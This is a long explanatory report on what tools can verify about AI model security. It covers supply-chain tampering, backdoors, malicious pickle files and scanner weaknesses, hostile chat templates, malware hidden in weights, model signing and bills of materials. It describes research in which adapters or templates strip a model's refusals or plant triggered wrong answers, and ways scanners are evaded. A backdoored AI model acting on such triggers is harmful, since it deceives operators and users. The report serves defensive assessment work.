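# Can an AI model's security be assessed from end to end? What current tools can and cannot verify

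## What it would mean to assess a model's security from end to end

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. How it does this depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusted while processing large amounts of data. Few organisations train a large model themselves. Most download one that somebody else built, or use one through a provider's service, and connect it to their own documents, customers and code. Anything that happened to the model before it reached them can affect them, which is why government security agencies advise them to check that a model is genuine, carries no malicious code and behaves as expected.

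Assessing a model's security means gathering evidence on such points and judging how much can be concluded from it. When Microsoft released research on detecting tampered models in February 2026, it said that language models, which read and write text, require "end-to-end integrity protections from development through deployment", as any complex software does. Few people would object to this broad aim, but it is much less clear what an assessor would have to do to meet it. That depends on what a model consists of, which failures matter and how strong a conclusion the assessor wants.

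### How a model comes about, and who can tamper with it

An organisation that downloads a model gets a set of files called the model artefact. The weights make up nearly all of its size. The artefact also includes a configuration file that records the model's layout, a tokenizer that splits text into the short units (tokens) the model works on, usually a chat template that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects, and sometimes program code. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if its maker keeps the training data and training code private. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through a service.

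*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes the stages a model goes through from raw data to running service. A developer first gathers data, much of it from the public web, filters it and has people or software label part of it. Pretraining then sets the model's weights using a very large dataset, which only a few organisations can afford to do. Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model with a smaller dataset, for example to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Other parties often modify the model further. They fine-tune it again, train an adapter (a small add-on set of weights that leaves the original untouched), merge several models by averaging their weights, or round the weights to lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Somebody packages the result and uploads it to a registry such as Hugging Face, the main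 public hub for open-weight models. An operator then deploys it, adding standing instructions, document stores, filters and connections to other software.

| Stage | Who could tamper | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Anyone who can edit a page that the developer collects; labelling contractors | Examples and labels |
| Pretraining | Insiders; intruders in the training cluster; authors of the software libraries it uses | The training run and the weights |
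| Fine-tuning and merging | Suppliers of base models, adapters or fine-tuning data | The weights, including learned refusals |
| Packaging and distribution | Uploaders; anyone who takes over a publisher's account or build system | Any file in the artefact, including code |
| Deployment | Operators' staff; software suppliers; the provider of a closed model | Instructions, filters, documents, or which model answers |

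Most rows of the table are supported by an incident or a demonstrated attack. Cesarano and Monperrus cite work by Carlini and colleagues that put the cost of a practical attack on web-scale training data at $60. They also cite the February 2024 disclosure of roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, to publish a release that stole cloud credentials. For the fine-tuning stage, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which merging a malicious adapter into a small Qwen model, without further training, cut its refusal rate from 98–99% to 9–10%. Accuracy on the user's own task changed by at most about one percentage point, so an operator who watched only task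 performance would have noticed very little.

### Which properties an assessor may want

Somebody who asks whether a model is secure may have any of the following in mind:

- The file is the one its publisher released, with no alteration on the way.
- Loading the file runs no hostile code.
- Training planted no hidden behaviour. The usual worry is a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. An attacker can plant one through data poisoning, which is tampering with the training data, or by altering the weights directly.
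- Hostile inputs do not subvert the model, whether they come from a user or from a web page or email that the model reads in the course of its work.
- The model does not leak secrets, such as personal records from its training data or confidential instructions from its operator.

A model can have some of these properties and lack others. A genuine file may contain a backdoor that its publisher missed or inserted. Clean weights may come in a package that contains malware. A model with no problems in its history may still obey an instruction that a stranger hid in an email. So a verdict of "secure" means very little unless the assessor names the property.

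A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal: making the model misbehave (integrity), extracting information about its data or weights (privacy), or keeping others from using it (availability). The list above leaves out availability because an operator usually notices when a model stops answering, while failures in any of the five listed properties can go unnoticed for a long time.

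How useful a model is to attackers is a different question from whether it is secure. Vassilev, in slides for NIST in 2025, lists misuse as a separate fourth goal, which he defines as deliberately circumventing the restrictions that an owner has placed on a system's use. The two questions overlap when an attacker gets past those restrictions. If a crafted prompt defeats a model's refusals, a hostile input has subverted the model, which is a security failure. But the model's ability to write working attack code, which the refusals had blocked, is a question of capability. A model may be very good at writing such code even if it is genuine and unaltered, or too weak to help anyone even if it is backdoored.

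### Two readings of "end to end"

The phrase "end to end" can mean either that every stage of a model's life gets some check or that the checks together justify a conclusion about the whole model. People who use the phrase rarely specify which they mean, though the first is a much weaker claim than the second.

A model can pass a check at every stage and still contain a backdoor. Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model in which an intruder in the developer's training cluster has secretly planted one. The developer screened the training data and correctly found it clean, since the intruder altered the training run and not the data. The cluster issued an attestation, a signed statement that a stated process ran on stated inputs, and the signature is valid. The bank confirms that its copy matches the published file, and a malware scan finds nothing. The bank then runs several thousand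 test questions, and the answers look fine because none of the questions happens to contain the backdoor's trigger.

The core of this case comes from Cesarano and Monperrus, who point out that attestation moves trust from the artefact to whoever controls the signing system. None of the bank's checks could have exposed an altered training run. To reach a conclusion about the whole, an assessor would have to list the ways a backdoor could get in, match each with a check that could expose it, and show that the object leaving each stage is the one that entered the next.

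Even sound checks on every component can miss a security problem, because components interact. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, built pairs of adapters that behave well separately and tested them on three open-weight models. With either adapter loaded alone, the models complied with none of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, according to the automated judge LlamaGuard3. With both loaded, they complied with 98 to 100% of the requests. A second automated judge also found no compliance with either adapter alone, but gave a lower figure for the pair, 80 to 91%. Pairing either adapter with an unrelated one caused no comparable increase, so the effect did not come from merging adapters in general.

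Ding concludes that a platform cannot solve this problem by checking combinations, since a repository of 10,000 adapters contains about 50 million possible pairs, not counting larger combinations. The problem is much smaller for an operator who knows exactly which adapters are going into production and can test that single combination. Such a test would catch Ding's pair, because the combined model complies with plainly worded harmful requests, but it would very likely miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

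In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call the underlying mistake an abstraction error, in which an assessor treats a partial or simplified object as enough to judge the whole. Grzelak, Olive and Pande make a similar point about products in a Google white paper, *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*. They argue that "true end-to-end assurance" requires adversarial tests of the model as part of the product, including how it interacts with other software. Such tests address interaction between components, but they do not help the bank, whose problem is a trigger that no tester knows.

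### Proofs, statistical bounds and empty searches

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of robustness as an assessment of whether evidence supports a stated claim, within a stated scope and by stated criteria. Some kinds of results can support a claim more firmly than others.

The strongest kind is a proof, which covers every case within its stated scope. For example, a proof might show that changing an image by less than a given amount never alters a classifier's answer. Checks on file identity come close to this strength. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and for the hash functions in current use, nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Guarantees about a model's behaviour are much weaker. NIST observes that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no information-theoretic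 security proofs, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice.

A statistical bound limits how often something goes wrong. If a tester draws *n* inputs at random and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that the model handles all of them properly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The claim holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and attackers do not choose their inputs at random. A backdoor might respond only to one exact phrase of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10^16 such phrases, and a tester who tried a million every second would need more than 300 years to try them all. The measured failure rate would be practically zero, even though someone who knew the phrase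 could trigger the backdoor every time.

Grzelak and colleagues make the same point in general terms, arguing that tests on a sample of inputs cannot rule out bad behaviour on another input crafted to cause it. They add that large language models may give different answers to the same prompt, so a few good results do not prove that a model will always behave well, even on the prompts tested.

Most security work on models yields only a search that found nothing, which is weaker evidence than a proof or a bound. This includes most scans and red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail as an attacker would. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if one existed. Assessors can estimate that likelihood by planting known backdoors in test copies and counting how many they find, but the estimate applies only to backdoors of the planted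 kind. Brundage and colleagues give an example of careful wording for their lowest level of assurance, in which the auditor reports finding no evidence of a dangerous capability within a three-week evaluation through a provider's interface. They say that such an audit cannot detect intentional concealment.

Microsoft describes testing for known behaviours as relatively straightforward, and assurance against unknown or evolving manipulation as the more critical challenge. A tester who suspects a particular trigger can enter it and watch how the model responds. Without a suspected trigger, the tester doesn't know which input to try or what misbehaviour to look for, so the model may still have been manipulated even if the search finds nothing.

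### What the assessor can reach

With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Full-pipeline access extends to the training data, code, logs and records of the people and machines involved. Definitions vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data and the training pipeline as part of white-box access, which it says the model's owner typically has. Separating white-box from full-pipeline access is more useful for security assessment, because someone who downloads an open-weight model has all its weights but may know almost nothing about how they were produced.

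An assessor with black-box access can examine a model's behaviour, but cannot hash or scan the model file, or confirm that the model answering today is the one that answered last month. An enterprise that deploys a closed model is in a slightly better position, which *AI Forensics* calls grey-box. It holds its own logs, instructions, document stores and records of the model's actions, but not the weights or the training data.

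White-box access lets an assessor check the file's identity, look for embedded code and search the weights for signs of a backdoor, but it does not guarantee that the search can succeed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a theoretical paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, defines a backdoor as undetectable when no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. It shows that such backdoors exist both for algorithms that may only query the model and for algorithms that receive its complete description. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), by Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, explains that the strongest white-box result concerns a model class far simpler than a language model and rests on a cryptographic assumption.

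Answering questions about a model's history, such as whether anyone poisoned the data or whether the declared training run is the one that took place, requires access to the full pipeline, which outsiders seldom get. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often encounter behaviour that controlled tests miss, so no single actor sees everything. Deeper audits are also more expensive. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of whole companies, and roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and several million dollars a year for the highest two. In January 2026 they judged the highest two not yet feasible.

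### How this differs from checking ordinary software

An assessor of conventional software can read the source code, and a second party can repeat the build. Cesarano and Monperrus divide the components of an AI system into "symbolic" and "trained" artefacts. Symbolic artefacts include scripts, configuration files and prompt templates, and an expert can work out their behaviour from their contents. Weights are trained artefacts, and nobody can infer what they do from inspection alone. Training data is the nearest equivalent to source code, but it is harder to review. Grzelak and colleagues note that changing the data can matter as much as changing code, but that code review and unit tests are difficult to apply to datasets with billions of entries.

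Repeating the training also fails as a check, because two untampered runs of the same procedure end with different weights. Graphics processors finish their work in varying order, and the order of additions changes how computers round the results. These tiny differences compound over millions of steps. A reproducible build, by contrast, turns the same source, in the same environment, into a program that is identical bit for bit, so a second party can recompile it and treat any mismatch as a sign of tampering. If the bank in the earlier example paid for a second training run on clean machines, the hashes would differ whether or not an intruder had tampered with the first run.

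No operator reads all the conventional code in an AI system. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical stack of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that it pulled in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Nearly four lines came in through indirect dependencies for every line an operator had chosen. Still, conventional code has the advantage that someone with a strong enough reason could read a suspect component, or rebuild it if the build is reproducible.

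Parts of a model's production share this advantage. Preparing the data, converting file formats and rounding the weights can all be deterministic, so a second party can repeat these steps and compare the results by hash. Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking those steps this way and using signed evidence about the process only for the training run. This would shrink the part of the pipeline that nobody can verify independently, but that part would still include the training run, where the intruder in the bank's case was working.

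## Malicious code in model files and the scanners that look for it

An assessor can check a model's files for hostile code without understanding its weights, because the code is conventional software. The check matters because loading a model often runs code that somebody else put in the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers have uploaded models to Hugging Face that steal credentials or open a remote connection into the victim's machine.

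### How loading a model can run code

Most of the known attacks use pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. In memory, a trained model is a set of linked objects, such as layers, arrays of weights and settings. Pickle saves them as a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and any program that loads the file carries out the instructions one by one. Some instructions import a Python function by name, and others call an imported function with arguments taken from the file.

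An ordinary pickle model file calls functions for harmless work, such as turning a block of bytes back into an array of weights. But the format accepts almost any function on the machine, including `os.system`, which passes a command to the operating system. If a file calls it, the command runs as soon as somebody loads the model. People have warned about this since at least 2011, well before pickle became a common format for sharing models.

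Malicious code can also arrive in custom loading scripts. Some publishers ship Python scripts with a model's weights because the standard libraries don't support its design. To load such a model with Hugging Face's Transformers library, users must turn on the `trust_remote_code` option, which lets the library download the scripts and run them with the user's privileges. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The study also examined several hundred developer discussions and found that many users wrongly believed the option only let the library read a model's descriptive data.

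The chat template is also a small program, usually written in Jinja2, that runs every time someone sends the model a message. In 2024 the developers of llama-cpp-python, a library for running models, fixed a flaw that let a template run arbitrary code on the host machine. A template can still do harm in fully patched software, because its normal function is to assemble the text the model reads, and it can add instructions to that text.

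### What a scanner does

A static scanner examines a pickle file without loading it. It first unpacks the file, since a PyTorch model is usually an archive containing one or more pickle streams. It then reads the instructions in each stream and lists the functions they would import. Finally, it compares these functions with a stored list of forbidden or permitted ones and reports any that are forbidden or unknown.

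A scanner unpacks files with its own code, which may not find everything that the loading library would find. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, ran three widely used scanners on seven malicious files that exploit this mismatch, and none of the scanners could analyse any of the files. A file can also refer to a function indirectly, so that the function's name never appears. Qin and colleagues discovered one way to do this and built two test files that use it. The scanner ModelScan analysed both and reported nothing.

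ModelScan and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, print a warning about a dangerous import but don't show what the file does with it, so even an accurate warning can be unhelpful. The function `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, often triggers the warning. It can help an attacker, but the popular YOLO image-recognition models also use it for legitimate reasons. Someone who gets this warning has to read the file's instructions to find out whether the use is malicious.

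Whether a scanner uses a deny-list or an allow-list largely determines which errors it makes. ModelScan relies on a deny-list of dangerous functions, so it misses attacks that use unlisted ones. Popular Python libraries contain many such functions, which can run code as a side effect. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested scanners on 57 examples collected by an attack project called PickleCloak. ModelScan detected none, and PickleScan, which combines a deny-list with an allow-list, detected seven.

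Fickling, a scanner from the security company Trail of Bits, flags everything that is not on its allow-list. It detected all 57. However, its default list permits only a few basic functions, and nearly every real model needs more.

PyTorch's "weights-only" loader, the default since version 2.6, stops when a file references a function outside an allow-list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that this loader would block. Some libraries turn off this protection so that their models keep working, which leaves their users dependent on scanners again.

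A third approach is to load the file in isolation and record what it does. ModelTracer, for example, logs the requests that the loading process makes to the operating system. This avoids the problem of disguised function names, but the log covers only one run, and malicious code may stay inactive if it detects a test environment. The tool also relies on its own deny-list of suspicious actions.

### How often scanners are wrong

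Three recent comparisons give error rates for these tools. Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious and 252 benign files, Qin and colleagues used 92 and 959, and Pradhan and colleagues used 3,000 of each. Each cell in the table gives the share of malicious files the tool missed, then the share of benign files it wrongly flagged or blocked.

| Tool | Method | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Pradhan and colleagues |
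|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Deny-list | 10.7% / 6.3% | 8.4% / 4.9% | 100% / 0% |
| PickleScan | Deny-list and allow-list | not tested | 0% / 28.7% | 100% / 0% |
| Fickling | Allow-list | not tested | 1.2% / 99.5% | 0% / 94.5% |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | Allow-list during loading | 0% / 37.7% | not tested | 32.0% / 1.8% |
| ModelTracer | Running the file | 47.6% / 0% | not tested | 10.6% / 0% |
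| PickleBall | Allow-list for each library | 0% / 20.2% | not tested | not tested |
| DITTO | Simulated loading and a language model | not tested | 0% / 0.7% | not tested |

The rates for a single tool vary so much because they depend on which files the researchers chose. Pradhan and colleagues built their malicious files specifically to get past scanners, so their miss rates reflect attacks by a determined attacker, not the average malicious upload. Their attacks also required the victim to install or download something besides the model file. For benign files, they used models that Hugging Face's scanners had already passed. PickleScan is one of those scanners, so its false positive rate of zero is weak evidence that it rarely flags safe files.

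The weights-only loader's results also depend on the sample. All 95 benign models that it blocked in the Kellas comparison came from four libraries, and it loaded every model from the other twelve. A team that works only with those twelve might notice no difference after turning the loader on, but one that uses YOLO models would have to change the list before it could use the loader.

Kellas and colleagues also examined why the tools missed files. ModelScan missed nine. Five used functions absent from its deny-list, three fetched more code while loading, and the scanner stopped reading the remaining one too early. ModelTracer missed 40 because it raises an alert for only four kinds of request, which cover starting programs, opening network connections and changing file permissions. It therefore did not detect malicious files that read or overwrote data. It did better on the files from Pradhan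 and colleagues, probably because many of their payloads started programs or opened connections.

The figures from Qin and colleagues need a further correction because they count only files that a tool managed to scan. PickleScan's miss rate of zero leaves out the seven malicious files that it could not analyse. ModelScan failed to analyse about a fifth of the whole collection. An operator can treat a failed scan as a failed check, but must first make sure that the tool reports such failures clearly.

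PickleBall and DITTO are designed to reduce false alarms without missing attacks. PickleBall, developed by Kellas and colleagues, analyses the source code of the library that produced a model to determine which functions the library's models legitimately need, and permits only those. It blocked all the malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the benign ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. Its developers acknowledge that an attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into an attack, though they knew of no case.

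DITTO follows the same loading path as the real library but simulates risky operations instead of performing them. It then gives a language model the relevant part of the record and asks it whether the file is doing anything besides rebuilding a model. The low error rates in the table come from the developers' own benchmark and depend on which language model is used. DITTO missed no malicious files with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default, but missed 24 of the 92 with GPT-4.1-nano. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no errors. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO passed the one preliminary test of this that Qin and colleagues report, but a single test is weak evidence that it can withstand attackers who keep trying.

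False alarms matter a great deal because malicious models seem to be rare. Pradhan and colleagues cite one project that scanned about 760,000 Hugging Face models and found 91 malicious ones, and another that found 14 among 12,793. Both counts omit whatever the detectors missed. At these rates, a batch of 10,000 pickle files would contain between one and eleven malicious ones. A scanner with a false positive rate of 4.9% would flag about 490 harmless files in that batch, and one with a rate of 28.7% would flag nearly 2,900. Staff who must investigate dozens or hundreds of false alarms for each real attack may well stop taking the alerts seriously.

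Hugging Face's own scan labels also include false alarms. Qin and colleagues collected its scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories. Hugging Face had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. They inspected all 21 unsafe-labelled files by hand and found nothing malicious. Another 685 pickle files had no valid scan result, and these were also harmless.

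Siddiq and colleagues compared five model hubs as of October 2025 and found that only Hugging Face had a documented system for scanning every upload. OpenMMLab, one of the others, relies on human review of contributions.

### How common unsafe formats still are

Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files in March 2025. The newest figure is 9.3%, from Qin and colleagues, who found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads.

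The 45% and 9% figures, from little more than a year apart, are not directly comparable. The earlier figure covers all popular repositories and the later one only new ones, and Qin and colleagues also checked doubtful files more carefully. The two figures do suggest that publishers of new models use pickle much less often, while many older models remain in circulation. Even among the new repositories, the most popular pickle file came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

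There seems to be no reliable count of how many models on the whole hub use safetensors, the main alternative to pickle. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) puts their share of models with weights at 6.6%. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) puts their number at over 700,000, which would be about a third of the hub and is hard to reconcile with the 6.6% figure.

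### What weight-only formats rule out and leave open

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 so that people could share weights without sharing executable code. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as a header, which records where each array of weights begins and ends, and the raw numbers. The format has no way to import or call a function, so a loader that follows it has nothing to execute. A malformed header might still crash a badly written loader, but the loader can prevent this by checking that the recorded positions are valid.

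This protection covers only the safetensors file. Many repositories also keep a pickle copy of the same weights for older software. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file for the training settings. An operator who wants the full benefit has to refuse all pickle files, not just check that a safetensors version exists.

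Custom scripts also remain a risk, and model scanners are poorly suited to detecting that risk. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and two similar tools on the repositories with custom code. The scanners, which are mainly meant to examine saved model files, reported nothing in the code that runs when a user loads the model. General-purpose code checkers did produce warnings. Among the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, Bandit flagged 7.7%, but 78% of its findings concerned the use of `assert` statements, which is low-risk. Semgrep flagged only 4.6%, but its findings were more serious. About 65% of the weaknesses it classified concerned unsafe loading of saved objects, the problem that pickle has, and about 19% concerned code that runs text as a program. CodeQL flagged 5.2%, and nearly all its alerts concerned comparisons whose timing could reveal a secret value. These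 checkers look for weaknesses, not malice, so their warnings don't measure how many of the scripts are hostile. For a particular model, the operator can read the scripts or choose a model that needs none.

#### Hostile chat templates

A chat template can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested this on 18 open-weight models from seven families. They altered each model's template so that when the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added hidden instructions to give subtly wrong answers. They asked 500 factual questions with the original and the altered template, each with and without the phrase. Average accuracy was about 90% with the original template. It fell to 15% with the altered template and the phrase, but stayed within about two percentage points of the original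 in the other conditions.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and document one case in which the site's security scan finished without a warning. The scanners were looking for code that attacks the computer, and the altered model's template only produced text. *BadTemplate* (2026) reports successful attacks of the same kind on six open and three closed models, so the weakness does not seem to be limited to one experiment.

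Templates are easy to inspect because they are readable text. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing a downloaded template with the original developer's version. They doubt that this would work across a whole hub, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons and every difference would raise an alarm. A single operator with one model can easily read the differences. Even a hub may be able to, since Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, a popular format that packs the weights and the template together.

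#### Data hidden in the weights

A file that contains only numbers can still carry a hidden program. The last few bits of each weight have almost no effect on a model's answers, so an attacker can replace them with data. In a model with seven billion weights, one bit per weight can hold 875 megabytes. *GrayShield* (2026) cites an earlier project, EvilModel, that hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in the image classifier AlexNet with little loss of accuracy. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to store data in the order of the weights.

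Ordinary malware scanners search for known sequences of bytes, which do not appear when the payload is spread across millions of model weights. Specialised detectors exist, but they were developed mainly for smaller networks. *MEASER* (2025), which describes a way to hide payloads in open-weight language models, reports that one such detector failed even at the smallest payload setting tested. It adds that the necessary analysis of billions of weights would require too much computation to be practical.

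An operator can also try to destroy a possible payload without first detecting it. *GrayShield*, for example, proposes overwriting the bits that might hold it. This works less well if the attacker anticipated it. *MEASER* adds error-correcting codes, so a defender would have to disturb the weights more to make its payload unreadable.

The danger from data hidden in a model's weights is limited because the payload cannot run by itself. Another program has to extract it and start it. That program could be in a pickle file, a custom script or unrelated software on the same machine. An operator who refuses pickle files and custom scripts removes the most convenient places for it. If the operator allows them, a scanner may not recognise the extraction code, which can look like routine arithmetic on weights.

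### What a clean scan establishes

The strength of a clean result depends mostly on the file format. If the weights are in safetensors and the operator runs no custom scripts, loading them should execute no code from the publisher, barring a flaw in the loader. This follows from the format's design and doesn't depend on a scanner's list. A pickle file that passes a strict allow-list offers weaker assurance. One that passes a deny-list offers weaker assurance still, because the result means only that a particular version of a tool found none of the functions on its list. The security company F5 Labs, quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, advises that "repository-level scanning should not be treated as a guarantee of safety".

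Even a perfect scanner of this kind would detect only malicious code. A backdoor learned in training consists of weights, which look like any other weights and call no functions. The bank's tampered model from the earlier example would therefore pass every scanner described here, whether it was saved in safetensors or pickle format.

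## Signatures, bills of materials and tests of a model's ancestry

An operator can compare hashes to detect that somebody has replaced a publisher's weights, which a malware scanner cannot do. But the operator has to know the correct hash, and an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can replace the hash on the download page as easily as the file. Digital signatures are meant to solve this problem. The publisher signs the file with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

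### How model signing works

The main format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

1. The publisher's signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
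2. The tool writes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of each file's path and hash.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The publisher uploads the signature as a separate file and leaves the model files unchanged.
5. After downloading everything, the user's tool recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

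One signature covers the whole manifest, so it can protect the configuration, tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the signature file also contains what is needed to check the signature, such as a public key or certificates. An attacker could produce such a file too, with a forged signature and a matching key, so the user needs an independent reason to believe that the key belongs to the publisher.

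A certificate can provide that reason. It is a signed statement, usually from an authority that the user already trusts, that a certain public key belongs to a certain organisation. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A customer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs one command that reports whether verification succeeded. The drawback is that the publisher must protect the private key for as long as it remains in use. Anyone who steals it can sign anything in the publisher's name until users learn to reject the key.

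Keyless signing uses a key for only a few minutes, so the publisher does not have to store one for years. With Sigstore, the most common system, the publisher logs in through an existing account, such as one with Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a newly created key. The publisher signs the manifest and discards the key, and Sigstore records the event in a public log. Anyone can add entries to the log, but nobody should be able to remove them.

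The log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so users can check the signature long after the certificate expires. Somebody who takes over the publisher's account can still sign a malicious model, but the signature leaves a public entry in the log that the publisher may notice. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, recommends keyless signing in the foundation's podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026). He adds that OMS also supports conventional keys and certificates because many organisations don't yet use Sigstore.

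### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the signing key or account signed these exact files, but not that the files were harmless. In the earlier bank example, the developer would have signed the backdoored weights in good faith, and the signature would have been valid.

Signing earlier in the process helps with some attacks of this kind. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a set of industry recommendations, advises developers to sign each checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of a model) and verify it before training continues. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by tampering with a checkpoint. Verification could have detected that tampering, but it would not detect an intruder altering the training process while it is running, because the developer would sign the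 altered result.

The user also has to know whose signature to expect and tell the tool which signer to accept. Maruseac says that several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models, and that security researchers set up some of them to show that a model's name proves little. Any of those accounts could produce a valid signature for its own upload, so checking that a signature exists is not enough.

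Some publishers sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and metadata, which signatures often don't cover because people treat them as files anyone may edit. Signing the whole release and verifying the signature when the model runs would stop the attack, but the paper says publishers on open hubs rarely do this. A signature that covers only the weights would also miss the hostile chat templates described earlier.

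Many operators run a quantised version of a model, in which the weights are rounded. Rounding changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this gap between signed and running models. Whoever made the quantised version can sign it, but then the user has to trust that person as well. If the rounding is deterministic, the user can avoid this by repeating it on the signed original.

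Nobody seems to have published a count of how many models carry signatures or how many users verify them. Known adoption is concentrated in a few places, including NVIDIA's catalogue and a prototype, described by OpenSSF, that automatically signs models uploaded to Kaggle, Google's model hub. Automatic signing is convenient, but it protects a model only from the time of upload. Maruseac hopes that libraries such as PyTorch will one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification. For now, most users would have to run the check themselves.

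### What a bill of materials records

A signature covers a model's files but does not record what went into them. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is supposed to do this with a structured list of the model's datasets, base model, licence, software and other components. It is most useful when something goes wrong. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, for example, an organisation with good AIBOMs can quickly find which of its models used it.

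The entries in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) are only as reliable as the person or program that supplied them. An AIBOM generated from a model's public page repeats what the publisher wrote there. Signing the AIBOM proves who issued it, but not that the entries are true. Some newer tools record the inputs during training and sign the record, so it depends less on the publisher's memory and honesty.

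Public information about a model is often too incomplete to fill in an AIBOM. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool from the security organisation OWASP to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool scores each AIBOM out of 100, adding points for each field it can fill and deducting some when important fields are missing. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

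Even these scores somewhat overstate how complete the AIBOMs are, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields that every AIBOM in the study contained, such as a serial number and the format's version. The model-card category, which includes training data, evaluation and limitations, was on average only 19.5% complete. About 73% of the AIBOMs included a licence, but only 39% named any dataset and 25% gave training settings.

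Erfan and colleagues measured what an outsider can extract from Hugging Face pages, so their results don't show how complete an AIBOM would be if the publisher wrote it. They also checked only whether a field had content, not whether the content was correct. A dataset's name alone would not be enough to trace poisoned data, because datasets change. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording each source's exact version, origin and hash, and how the developer processed it.

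### How tests of ancestry work

Hugging Face lets publishers name the model they derived theirs from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. A test can instead look for evidence of the parent in a model's weights.

Such tests work because training normally starts from random numbers. Two models that different teams trained from scratch have unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning, by contrast, usually moves each weight only a little from its starting value. A test can therefore take weights from the same positions in two models, treat them as two long lists **a** and **b**, and compute their cosine similarity:

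cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

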